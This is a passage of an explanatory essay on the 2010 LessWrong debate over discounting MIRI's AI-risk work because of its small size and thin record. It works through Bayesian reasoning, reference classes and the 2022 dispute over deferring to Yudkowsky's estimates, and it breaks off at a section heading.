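# Discounting AI existential risk work by multiplying low probabilities, and the Bayesian objections

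## The argument and the probability theory it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Since the early 2000s, a small number of people have claimed that artificial intelligence poses an existential risk large enough to justify work on it now. Some critics answered with the discounting argument, which says that hardly anyone ever matters to the fate of humanity, that the people making this claim have little technical work to show, and that both facts should lower confidence in their cause. The argument took shape in August 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, in a dispute over a small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most participants shared a Bayesian outlook, meaning that they treated degrees of belief as probabilities and expected evidence to change them by calculable amounts.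 They disagreed about which probabilities to multiply and what the product was the probability of.

### What MIRI asked donors to believe

In 2010 MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or SIAI. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays made up much of LessWrong's early content. The institute wanted to bring about Friendly AI, its name for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity, and it feared that an AI built without that aim would destroy us. It ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, and a programme for visiting fellows. The fellows' work had included a formal theory of how an agent should make decisions, according to notes from an interview by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011).

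It was very small. A commenter who looked up its 2008 tax filing reported total employee expenses of about $200,000. One donor, who self-described as "only upper middle class", had covered more than 3 percent of a year's operating costs.

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), the LessWrong user multifoliaterose, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, reduced MIRI's appeal to two claims. The first was that an organization with MIRI's resources could, at the margin, do most to prevent existential catastrophe by promoting research on Friendly AI, working against unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought. The second was that giving to MIRI was the most cost-effective way for a donor to reduce existential risk. A donor could accept that Friendly AI was the right problem and still doubt that MIRI's staff would make progress on it.

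### The dispute of August 2010

The argument began when a user called XiXiDu asked, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, for the data behind the institute's estimates. XiXiDu thought the institute justified action by calculating probabilities and utilities from a few propositions, and that outsiders had no way to judge the nested estimates. The reasoning could be internally consistent and still have no foundation. XiXiDu could find no peer review or third-party examination, and asked why other people familiar with the ideas, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were not using all their influence to warn the public.

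Yudkowsky first took XiXiDu's post for an attack by someone uninvolved, and apologized when he learned that XiXiDu was a MIRI donor.

His reply went through the post point by point. He wrote that if a claim is hard to judge, the probability one assigns to it should reflect that difficulty. The donor then discounts the value of each option by the probability that the claims behind it are true, and gives to the option with the highest discounted value per dollar. He considered suspending judgment unrealistic because the donor has to do something with the money. He referred XiXiDu to Hanson and Yudkowsky's online debate from late 2008 on whether an AI could improve itself explosively, which participants called "foom". He gave no figures, so XiXiDu's request for a calculation went unanswered.

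Another user who answered thought that many criticisms of MIRI came from "not being Bayesian enough". This commenter argued that people who act only on what controlled experiments have established will ignore the far future altogether, because nobody can have that kind of evidence about it. Someone else answered the question about outside experts by citing the philosopher David Chalmers, who put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 at "somewhat more than one-half". His estimate is some evidence that the worry was not confined to one man, but it doesn't show that MIRI in particular could do anything about it.

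In the same month, multifoliaterose published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), which is mainly about persuasion. Yudkowsky had made remarks that readers could easily take to mean that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's. Multifoliaterose wrote that readers couldn't check such a claim, so they disbelieved it, and their disbelief spread to the whole subject of existential risk. He concluded that donations to MIRI probably did net harm, but mentioned that Carl Shulman, who was close to the institute, had weighed the same effect and thought the balance was positive.

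In a comment under that post, a user called JRMayne turned from public relations to probability. JRMayne read Yudkowsky's statements as a claim to be the most important person in human history. This seemed so mistaken and so confident to JRMayne that he or she now thought the institute far less likely to produce anything useful. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, multifoliaterose quoted the comment and added that the modern world is so complicated that nobody has good reason to hold such a belief about themselves before they have visibly and decisively changed humanity's fate.

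The comment has weaknesses as evidence. It rests on JRMayne's reading of what Yudkowsky had implied but not said in those words. multifoliaterose later added a note to his post saying he was much less confident of that reading after another user pointed him to an essay in which Yudkowsky publicly doubted his own abilities. JRMayne also called existential risk serious and under-discussed, so this discount applied only to the institute.

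### The argument in four steps

The posts and comments of that month contain the discounting argument in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Very few people ever matter this much to the fate of humanity.
2. The group shows little technical achievement.
3. So the group is probably not important.
4. So credence in the cause, meaning the probability one assigns to it, should fall.

The opening premise is a claim about frequency, and few people would deny it in some form. The premise about achievement came mostly from the comment threads. One commenter under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* granted that Yudkowsky had assembled existing ideas into a coherent framework, but found little in it that was new and no proof of the mathematical skill the project would need. Another gave the example of Einstein, who never found a unified field theory, although he had already had comparable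 insights and was perhaps the person of his time most likely to find one. If a record like Einstein's does not make success likely, a group without one has less reason to expect it. A third user replied that MIRI, in its own overview, said only that it wanted to grow into something comparable to the Manhattan Project, partly by recruiting more researchers.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Someone who reads MIRI's publications might understandably discount its prospects, but it is less clear why the danger from AI should shrink because the people worried about it have published little. The listeners multifoliaterose described let their low opinion of a speaker become a low opinion of the cause. This is a psychological reaction, which he said happens whether or not the speaker is right. In the first long reply to *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, a commenter broke the matter into separate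 claims and observed that, of those needed to show that someone's work on Friendly AI is important, only one is about the person and the rest are about the world.

XiXiDu's post comes close to a better version of step 4. A reader who cannot check the arguments has to rely partly on the judgment of the people who make them. If those people seem to judge badly on matters the reader can check, the reader has less reason to trust them on the rest. How far the reader's credence in the cause then falls depends on how much it rested on that trust.

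### Combining and revising probabilities

All the probabilities in this part are invented illustrations.

The product rule gives the probability that two things are both true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A is true. With more than two claims, each new factor is the probability of the next claim given that all the earlier ones are true.

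People who multiply probabilities through an argument often fail to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. XiXiDu's later post *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* lists five premises that must all hold before an AI improves itself explosively. Fast self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible; it must be the default result of creating a general AI; and humans must develop such an AI quickly. If a reader considers the first three separately and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the product is 0.144. This is too low because it counts the same doubt more than once. Whatever is economically feasible is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, so the probability that all three hold is just the probability of economic feasibility, 0.3. Multiplying the conditional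 probabilities gives the same answer, 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3.

XiXiDu's formula is correct as written because it represents the probability that all the premises are true. The mistake arises only when someone fills it in by guessing each premise's probability separately.

A second formula in the post gives the probability that MIRI is a worthwhile charity. It combines four further premises: that the institute can solve Friendly AI, that it does not increase the risks from AI, that it does not bring about outcomes of negative value, and that supporting it now makes sense. XiXiDu assumed the first five premises throughout that part of the post, so the result is conditional on them. If explosive self-improvement has a probability of 0.1, and MIRI is worthwhile with probability 0.2 given that it happens, the probability of both is 0.02. The probability of the danger is still 0.1, and a critic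 who gives it as 0.02 has confused it with the probability that the danger is real and MIRI is worthwhile.

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 1 percent is 1 to 99.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the credence held before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, suppose the prior probability that a group is important is 1 percent, and the evidence is its thin technical record. If 50 percent of important groups and 95 percent of unimportant ones have such a record at this stage, the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The odds that the group is important then drop from 1:99 to about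 1:188, and the probability falls from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. If only 10 percent of important groups have such a record, the ratio is about 0.11 and the probability falls to about 0.1 percent.

The prior mostly determined the result in both cases. How much the record should change the estimate depends on how often important groups look unimpressive early on, and a reader can't learn that by studying the record more closely.

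Step 4 of the argument needs a separate likelihood ratio because the claim being tested is now that AI endangers humanity. This ratio is the probability of MIRI's thin record if the danger is real, divided by its probability if there is no danger. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and credence in the cause does not change. Someone who thinks a real danger would by now have attracted stronger researchers, with better results, will put the ratio below 1.

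A prior such as the 1 percent usually comes from a reference class, a set of similar cases in which one can count how often the thing happened. This approach is called the outside view, while the inside view judges a case by its own details. multifoliaterose explained his reference class in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, published that October. He shared GiveWell's default assumption that charities in the areas it had studied most fall far short of what they promise unless strong evidence shows otherwise. He thought the assumption was even safer for existential risk, because a group whose results lie far in the future has nothing fixed to check its own biases against. In an earlier comment he had gone much further, putting the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project below one in a billion.

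The reference class could be charities in general, groups that predicted a catastrophe, or the first few scientists to study a hazard that turned out to be real. If 1 in 1,000 groups in one class is important and 1 in 20 in another, the priors differ by a factor of 50, which is larger than either of the likelihood ratios above.

The remaining distinction is between conjunctive and disjunctive claims. A conjunctive claim is true only if several things all happen, so adding conditions can only lower its probability. If five independent conditions each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all of them hold is about 0.33. A disjunctive claim is true if at least one of several things happens, so adding routes to the result can only raise its probability. If there are three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.2, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about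 0.49.

XiXiDu called the case for AI risk strongly conjunctive. MIRI's defenders had said the opposite since 2010. When a sceptic commenting under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* objected that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will arrive, another user replied that the institute's main arguments relied more on disjunctions and "antipredictions". The user's example was an AI much smarter than people, which could do great harm with molecular machines, with engineered viruses or by breaking into essential computer systems. The argument does not require predicting which of these methods the AI would use. An antiprediction is a claim that sounds bold but only denies some special coincidence, such as human intelligence happening to sit at the limit of what is possible.

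The reply is sound but has two limits. First, the three routes are not independent. If a single safeguard would block all of them, they work or fail together, and the chance that at least one works falls back to 0.2. Second, all three depend on the much smarter AI existing and doing harm. If the probability of that is 0.5, even independent routes give only 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The case is therefore a conjunction that contains a disjunction, and describing it as only one or the other is incomplete.

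### What multifoliaterose took back

By October 2010 multifoliaterose regretted much of how he had argued. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* he wrote that he had been wrong to make personal criticisms without first trying other ways to reach his goal. He had learned from long conversations with Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, that he held "crucial misconceptions" about some of its activities, and he now thought that several of them did significant good. He also wrote that his pessimism about "Eliezer's Friendly AI project" applied only to an attempt by Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer collaborators to build a Friendly AI on their own. He allowed that Yudkowsky's advocacy and efforts to bring people together might be valuable.

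In February 2014 he added notes to the top of both August posts. He wrote that the post on public relations had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of MIRI, and that his concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than he thought at the time. The post on self-doubt, he wrote, had negative connotations that he would now avoid. In both notes he said that MIRI had changed substantially and that the criticisms did not apply to it in its present form. XiXiDu added a remark to his own post in January 2011, saying that it felt outdated and that he could do much better, but he left its conclusions as they were.

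These retractions are a reason not to use the 2010 posts as a description of MIRI in later years or as a judgment of Yudkowsky's character, but they do not show whether the four steps are good reasoning. A critic can apply the same steps to any small group with a large claim and few results, and multifoliaterose did not withdraw the sceptical prior he started from.

### What a judge of the argument has to decide

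Anyone who wants to accept or reject the discounting argument has to answer these questions, roughly in this order.

1. Does a doubt about the group carry over to the risk it studies, and if so, how much of it?
2. How rare is it for a small group to matter this much, and which reference class supplies the number?
3. Does our place in history, with perhaps a very large number of people still to come, make it improbable in itself that anyone alive today has such influence?
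4. How probable is a thin technical record if the group is on the right track?
5. What conditional probabilities belong to the stages of the case for AI risk, and how many routes lead to the same end?
6. Would the argument also dismiss claims that we know to be true, as Yudkowsky tried to show by reducing it to absurdity?
7. How much credence is enough to justify paying for the work?
8. How have the estimates people made in 2010 and afterwards fared against what happened?

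## Separating doubts about the group from doubts about the risk

The discounting argument ends by treating doubt about a group as doubt about the danger it works on. Someone who worked through the arguments should lose very little confidence that the danger is real on learning that the group is weak, while someone who mostly took the group's word for it may lose a good deal.

### The nine-claim list

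The first long comment under *The Importance of Self-Doubt* is a careful attempt to pull the two doubts apart. The commenter complained that the post lumped separate issues together, and listed nine claims about a person, X, who works on Friendly AI. In slightly shortened form they are:

1. The world is in danger, and saving it would matter more than most other things people can do.
2. Friendly AI is possible.
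3. Friendly AI, if possible, would help to save the world.
4. X's work contributes to developing Friendly AI, if it is possible.
5. X's work contributes to saving the world.
6. Most people's work does not.
7. X's activity is more important than most people's.
8. X believes that it is.
9. X has delusions of grandeur.

multifoliaterose had in effect gone from the eighth claim to the ninth. The commenter accepted this as a starting presumption, because in most cases such a belief is obviously false. But the presumption fails if X's activity really is that important, so a critic has to find out whether it is. The argument that it could be runs as follows. If Friendly AI is possible and would help to save the world, and X's work contributes to it, then X's work contributes to saving the world. If the world is also in danger, and most people's work does nothing about that, then X's activity is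 more important than most people's.

Only one of the argument's five premises, the one about X's contribution, concerns X. If X is vain or bad at mathematics, X may contribute little or nothing, but that makes Friendly AI no less possible and the world no safer. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky probably was overconfident about his technical contribution, but that this mattered less than multifoliaterose supposed, because even a small contribution would be very important if the other premises held.

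multifoliaterose agreed with almost all of this. He allowed that people working on Friendly AI could credibly think their work had a higher expected value than that of, say, 99.99 percent of the population. He did not allow that Yudkowsky could credibly think himself the most valuable human who had ever lived. JRMayne responded by adding stronger beliefs to the list, among them that nobody else can do X's work and that only X's project is likely to save the world. The additions show how modest the commenter's conclusion was. An argument that X matters more than most people does not defend the claim JRMayne had objected to, which was about the most important person in history.

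Other readers disputed the premise that most people's work does not help. One pointed out that farmers and chip designers sustain a technological world that may one day protect humanity from natural catastrophes. The commenter replied that the premise was about individuals, and that the future would not be significantly different if one such person had never existed. The reader then asked whether X's contribution also had to be significant, since the nearest reference class for X was the many clever people who had worked on AI without making a significant difference. The commenter denied having changed the argument.

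The reader had the stronger argument. If most people don't count because their absence would make no noticeable difference, X has to pass the same test, and a small contribution to a theory that nobody ends up using would not pass it. So although the record of comparable researchers is relevant, the doubt is still about X, and specifically about the size of X's contribution.

X could also be competent and right about the danger without being especially important. One commenter observed that a successful project would draw on many philosophical and technical results that people had developed for other purposes. The most likely routes to Friendly AI might even involve enhancing human intelligence or copying human minds onto computers, in which case the people in those fields would be contributing more than X.

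A related confusion arose over multifoliaterose's one-in-a-billion estimate of Yudkowsky's chances. A low estimate of one person's chances does not show how hard the problem is for everybody together, but one participant took this one to imply that the problem was insoluble, and asked whether progress would take a billion researchers of Yudkowsky's ability. Another replied that he had a very small chance of getting a couch down the stairs alone, but that he and a friend had a fairly good chance together. Similarly, a community of 100,000 researchers might be able to do things that each member had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing alone. The first participant conceded the point.

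### How far a thin record lowers each credence

The two doubts are logically separate, as the list shows, but their probabilities may still be linked, because the group can only matter if the danger is real. An example with invented figures shows how strong that link is.

Suppose a reader thinks the probability that the cause is real is 0.30. The group matters with probability 0.10 if the cause is real and cannot matter if it isn't, so the probability that the group matters is 0.03. The reader then learns that the group has a thin technical record, which has a probability of 0.5 if the group matters and 0.95 if it doesn't. The three possibilities are that the cause is real and the group matters, that the cause is real but the group doesn't matter, and that the cause isn't real.

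| Possibility | Before | Probability of a thin record | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause real, group matters | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.0150 | 0.016 |
| Cause real, group does not matter | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.2565 | 0.274 |
| Cause not real | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.6650 | 0.710 |

The products add up to 0.9365, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Credence that the group matters falls from 0.03 to 0.016, a loss of nearly half. Credence in the cause, the sum of the first two rows, falls from 0.30 to 0.29.

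Even much worse news about the group would not greatly change credence in the cause. If the record proved that the group did not matter, the first row would drop to zero and credence in the cause would settle at 0.27/0.97, or about 0.28. The drop is small because the reader never expected the group to matter, even if the danger was real. A reader who had thought the group would matter with probability 0.5, given a real danger, would go from 0.30 to about 0.25 on the same evidence. A thin record therefore lowers credence in the cause most for people who had tied the cause closely to the group, for instance by believing that a real danger would lead exactly this kind of group to emerge and help avert it.

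The calculation assumes that the record is evidence about the cause only through the group's success. In the table, a group that does not matter has the same 0.95 probability of a thin record whether or not the danger is real. Someone could reasonably reject this, because a real danger might tend to attract better researchers, or to offer problems on which even a failing group gets visible results. In that case, the second row should have a lower figure than the third. With 0.8 in place of 0.95 in the second row, credence in the cause falls to about 0.26. A critic who wants a much larger fall has to make a claim about how research fields grow, namely that a real danger would have made a thin record much less likely.

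### When the listener relies on the group's word

Unlike the reader in the table, XiXiDu could not check the institute's estimates for himself. Someone in that position relies on the group's testimony, so doubts about the group should affect what they conclude about the risk.

In another invented case, the listener starts with a credence of 5 percent in the cause. A reliable judge would endorse the cause with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. An unreliable judge would endorse it with probability 0.5 either way, so its endorsement carries no information. The listener does not know which kind of judge the group is, and thinks its reliability is independent of whether the cause is true.

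If the listener gives the group a 50 percent chance of being reliable, the probability of an endorsement is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 when the cause is true and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, so the endorsement raises credence from 5 percent to about 11 percent. If the listener puts reliability at 20 percent, the two probabilities become 0.58 and 0.42, the ratio is about 1.4, and credence rises to about 7 percent. An endorsement from a judge the listener knew to be reliable would raise it to 32 percent.

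In this case, doubt about the group lowers the listener's credence in the cause from 11 percent to 7. It can't lower that credence below the 5 percent the listener started with, because an endorsement that carries no information would leave it at 5 percent. To go lower, the listener would have to think the group is wrong more often than chance. Both sides in 2010 cited the LessWrong saying that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". Here it applies to the critic, who may ignore the endorsement of a group with bad judgment but may not treat it as evidence of safety.

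The reason for doubting the group's reliability also matters. People who make the discounting argument usually cite the group's short list of papers, but a group can be poor at proving theorems and still be right that a danger exists, since the two tasks call for different abilities. JRMayne's complaint about Yudkowsky's view of his own importance would bear more directly on the group's judgment than the short list does, if JRMayne had read him correctly.

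Yudkowsky replied in the thread that anyone who wants to know how to develop Friendly AI has to reason about Friendly AI "rather than reasoning about something else". This is good advice for someone who can follow that reasoning. *Epistemic deference*, a short note on when to adopt the view of someone who seems to know more, argues that deference only makes sense for a person who lacks the full story, because "arguments screen off authority". That is, once a listener has understood the reasons, the standing of the person who gave them adds no further evidence. In the illustration, the listener's credence would then depend on how good the arguments were, and the endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 1 whether or not the group was reliable.

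The full story, as the note describes it, includes the reasoning behind other people's positions as well as one's own, and few readers get that far. Most check some steps and trust someone else on the rest, so some of the doubt about the group still affects their view of the risk through the steps they have not checked.

Independent experts help in a different way, by raising credence before the group's testimony is counted. Suppose two other judges, whom the listener knows to be reliable, have each reached their own conclusion and endorsed the cause. Their endorsements raise credence from 5 percent to 81 percent. Adding the group's endorsement raises it to 91 percent if the group's reliability is 50 percent, and to about 85 percent if it is 20 percent. Doubts about the group still reduce the odds by the same factor as before, but a listener who rejects the group's testimony entirely is left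 with 81 percent instead of 5.

This works only if the experts are independent. If the group persuaded them of the danger and they never examined the arguments closely, their three endorsements add little evidence beyond the group's own view, and doubts about the group also apply to them.

### Garfinkel's case for deferring less to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay implying that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. The essay contained little new argument but alarmed many readers, some of whom seemed to be reacting mainly to the fact that Yudkowsky believed it. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people forming a view of AI risk should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.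 Garfinkel had published criticisms of the classic arguments for AI risk, but in this post he mostly set those arguments aside and examined how reliable Yudkowsky's judgment was.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* gives six examples. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI surpassing humans around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a few programmers with modest computing power to find a key insight, after which their AI would rewrite itself and soon overtake the world. Garfinkel thought the next decade's progress counted heavily against this, because it had taken huge amounts of computing power and data.

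The next two examples concern arguments rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky recalls putting the probability of catastrophe at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thought the arguments available then had too many gaps to support that figure. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on coherence arguments, which use a mathematical theorem about consistent preferences to draw conclusions about how advanced AI systems will behave. Garfinkel's last example is that Yudkowsky had apparently never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

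Garfinkel still took the risk seriously. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percentage terms, which he called "extremely high", and he thought AI might well deserve more attention than any other existential risk. He noted that many experts other than Yudkowsky were very concerned. He applied his discount to the further claim that doom was nearly certain, for which readers had little to go on besides Yudkowsky's confidence.

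Garfinkel admitted in the post that he had picked the six examples because they were bad, and that a fuller survey would have given a better impression. This selection weakens them as evidence about reliability. In the earlier illustration, lowering a listener's credence that a judge is reliable from 50 percent to 20 percent takes evidence that is four times as probable from an unreliable judge as from a reliable one. A random sample of forecasts might supply that, but someone who searches two decades of writing for mistakes will find them in nearly any author's work. If such a search would turn up six bad examples for 80 percent of reliable judges and 95 percent of unreliable ones, the listener's credence that the judge is reliable falls only to about 46 percent, and credence in the cause falls from 11 percent to 10.

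Some replies made a version of this objection. One critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned what he wrote at that age. Garfinkel answered that most 20-year-olds do not found an organization and spend years acting on the belief that a technology is about to kill everyone. He also found the old forecast strikingly similar to the new one. That makes it more relevant than an ordinary youthful error, though it is still only one case.

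The first long reply came from a critic who agreed that people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that he tended to be overconfident, but who thought the method was wrong. The critic argued that people who break new ground make big claims and inevitably get some of them wrong, while those with cleaner records often have them because they never claimed much. (Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008, had praised CYC, a project to build AI from hand-written knowledge that Garfinkel considered a clear dead end.) The critic also thought that deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that by this standard Yudkowsky had done better than almost anyone.

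Garfinkel replied that original thinkers' probability estimates don't necessarily deserve special weight. He wrote that by 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5 percent or 99 percent. He later added that being first with an idea can even count slightly against a person's estimate of it, because one way to be early is to be overconfident given the evidence at the time.

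As another way to handle overconfidence, the critic proposed correcting for it and still giving the person substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky puts 90 percent on the few claims that underlie his research, and other researchers put 10 percent on them. A listener could halve his figure to 45 percent, give it 30 percent of the weight, and give the rest to the others. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20 percent, compared with 10 percent if the listener ignored him. The critic thought that a factor of two rarely changes a decision in a field this uncertain.

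Another participant disagreed, using the example of money for preventing engineered pandemics. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, that money does lasting good in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is below 50 percent, it does lasting good in more than half of them. The two calculations do not really conflict, since halving a 90 percent confidence leaves plenty of room for other possibilities, while a 99.99 percent confidence taken literally leaves almost none. A listener who defers to Yudkowsky must choose between adopting his arguments, a corrected version of his numbers, or his numbers as stated. Only the last depends heavily on his being well calibrated, meaning that things he calls 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time.

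After the discussion, Garfinkel published a list of changes he would make to the post. He conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, about how much weight Yudkowsky deserved relative to others, and that he should have either defended it or presented the post as some evidence about reliability. He also said he should have explained how he chose the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he read through old papers and mailing lists and were quite plausibly a biased sample. He would have added caveats to the example about coherence arguments or left it out. He still thought the record suggested a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

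### Who studies the risk, and which arguments get written

Someone who distrusts any single person's judgment might turn to the average opinion of everyone who has studied the question. In a footnote, Garfinkel called this better than following Yudkowsky, but he warned that selection effects might bias the group toward overestimating the risk. A selection effect occurs when how people came to be in a sample is related to what they believe.

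Suppose 100 people read the case for AI risk and 20 find it convincing. Ten of those 20 spend years on the subject, and so do two of the 80 who were unconvinced. A survey of these 12 specialists would show that 10 of them, or 83 percent, find the case convincing, although only 20 percent of the original readers did. The specialists may all be honest and capable, but the survey leaves out the 78 unconvinced readers who turned to other things, and those readers left little in writing to explain why they were unconvinced.

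The illustration shows only that agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among people assigned to the subject at random. It doesn't justify correcting the 83 percent all the way down to 20. Some of the unconvinced readers will have given up after a page, and some of the convinced will have been persuaded because they understood the case better. Years of study also change minds in both directions.

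The same process affects the arguments, so it can mislead even a reader who defers to nobody. People who believe in a danger spend years improving the case for it, while skeptics seldom spend that long on the case against it. A careful reader therefore finds a polished argument on one side and a few quick objections on the other. This imbalance is poor evidence about who is right, because the literature would look much the same if the danger were imaginary.

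Arguments about the speed of AI progress may be an example. Garfinkel thought that the early case for AI risk relied on a very sudden jump in AI ability, and that its proponents had not answered many possible objections. Hanson had raised some in 2008, but others appeared in print only later, and a number of people in the field became more sympathetic to gradual progress after reading them. The objections didn't settle the matter, since several of Garfinkel's critics still expected sudden progress. But a reader who checked every published step in the mid-2000s could have become overconfident because nobody had yet written some of the replies. XiXiDu's complaint in 2010 that he could find no third-party examination of the institute's claims was therefore reasonable, and would have been even from a donor who could follow all of the arguments.

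## Setting a prior on the importance of a small group

In the earlier illustrations, a thin technical record cut the credence that a group matters by about half. A reader's prior can vary by much more. Someone can describe the same researcher as one of roughly 100 billion people ever born, or as one of perhaps 100 people working on a neglected problem, and these descriptions can lead to priors a hundred million times apart.

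### The one-in-a-billion estimate

In the comments under *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, Yudkowsky asked whether the post implied that nobody is ever allowed to believe they are saving the world. He objected to forbidding a conclusion because of what it would say about the believer's psychology, and then using that ban to settle questions of fact. multifoliaterose replied that he assigned a probability of less than 10⁻⁹ to Yudkowsky "playing a critical role on the Friendly AI project that you're working on", and that he thought Yudkowsky had greatly underestimated the difficulty.

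Yudkowsky replied that he wished the laws of argument let him declare that multifoliaterose had blown himself up, so that he could go home. He asked what multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky didn't. He added that if his beliefs about Friendly AI were different from multifoliaterose's but sane, his conclusions might be sane too, whatever pattern they seemed to match. He gave no estimate in return. Another user remarked that Yudkowsky had been careful never to state his chances, and that someone who put them at 0.5 percent would behave exactly the same way.

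One commenter noted that, read literally, the estimate's wording implied a probability of 1, since Yudkowsky was already MIRI's main researcher. He suggested splitting the claim into the probabilities that anyone ever creates Friendly AI, that MIRI contributed if someone does, and that Yudkowsky contributed if MIRI did. He then asked which of these was most responsible for the estimate being as low as 10⁻⁹.

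In October, multifoliaterose settled on a narrower claim, that Yudkowsky and a few collaborators would build a Friendly AI by themselves. This is far less likely than the broad claim. Yudkowsky could play a critical role by training the person who solves the problem, or by supplying an idea that a much larger project uses, and in both cases the narrow claim would be false. When a reader asked for a new figure for the narrow claim, multifoliaterose declined to give one yet. He thought people were bad at assigning numerical probabilities, especially small and unstable ones, and he wanted to learn more first. His doubt about such estimates is reasonable, but it also counts against the original figure.

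### Choosing the reference class

multifoliaterose had given his reasons in the August threads. He thought the world so complicated, and luck so important, that any given individual had only a very small probability of playing a crucial role in eliminating existential risk. He added some evidence from pure mathematics. In the previous 70 years or so he knew of only two people without a doctorate in mathematics or a related field who had produced something memorable, Kurt Heegner and Martin Demaine, and he considered both of them relatively minor. He compared MIRI to an imaginary institute founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians did not prove until the 1990s. The chance that anyone at such an institute would play a decisive part was very small.

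The mathematical evidence includes two successes but not the number of people who tried. Two successes would be a rate of 0.2 percent if 1,000 people without doctorates had spent years on research mathematics, but 0.0002 percent if a million had. (Both totals are invented, as are the unattributed figures in the rest of this section.) One respondent also pointed out that "amateur" can mean someone who isn't paid for the work or someone without a doctorate. Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI full time, so he was an amateur only in the second sense. The respondent thought that people without doctorates had a solid record in software.

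Pressed on this, multifoliaterose asked for a group that included Yudkowsky and whose members were likely to build a Friendly AI. He considered several himself. He thought the average person in the developed world was very unlikely to build one. Yudkowsky had no doctorate in AI, and multifoliaterose didn't count him as a programmer. High intelligence correlated only weakly with technological achievement, and writing a blog about rationality was no evidence of the right skills. His opponent proposed the people who had publicly said they intended to try to build a Friendly AI, who certainly numbered fewer than 1,000. The opponent argued that anyone who made a breakthrough that brought human-level AI within reach would almost certainly recruit from that group.

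multifoliaterose agreed that this was a better class than his own. But he expected it to grow enormously after any such breakthrough, and he noted that declaring an interest doesn't give a person the skills. He kept to 10⁻⁹. He said he would go up to about 10⁻⁶ if Yudkowsky showed a strong ability to attract and work with collaborators, including leading academics.

His search was poorly suited to defending his number. Failing to find a class whose members are *likely* to build a Friendly AI shows that Yudkowsky's chance is not high, which almost everyone in the thread accepted, but it doesn't help anyone choose between one in a thousand and one in a billion. The jump to 10⁻⁶ also means that a factor of 1,000 in the estimate depended on how well Yudkowsky worked with other people. A participant in a three-day workshop at the institute reported no particular difficulty in that respect. multifoliaterose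 answered, correctly, that workshop attendees are a selected sample, but that leaves very little evidence either way.

Another opponent tried to estimate the probability from its components. He put the probability of human-level AI in the not-too-distant future at 0.8, but was willing to use 0.01. He then assumed ten critical roles, filled at random from everyone who might plausibly work on the problem. With the lower figure, a result of 10⁻⁹ would require 100 million candidates as well qualified as Yudkowsky. He counted only 3.3 million people in all computer and mathematical occupations, of whom perhaps 1 in 100 had heard of Friendly AI. If those 33,000 people are the candidates, the same calculation gives each a probability of about 3 in a million.

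multifoliaterose had two good replies. The calculation left out the possibility that someone builds an unfriendly AI first, and it treated the candidates as equals, whereas he believed that the productivity of researchers varies by many orders of magnitude. Suppose the chance that the first such AI is friendly is 1 percent. Each candidate is then down to about 3 in 100 million, and if Yudkowsky's chance is a thirtieth of the average, the result is one in a billion.

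So the number can be reached, but only by taking a pessimistic value at every step and then being sure of all of them. Another commenter in the thread showed what happens without that certainty. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that the right figure is one in a billion, and a one in ten chance that it is one in 10,000. The overall probability is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000. The pessimistic model, although nine times as likely to be right, contributes almost nothing to the total.

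### From 100 billion people to 100 researchers

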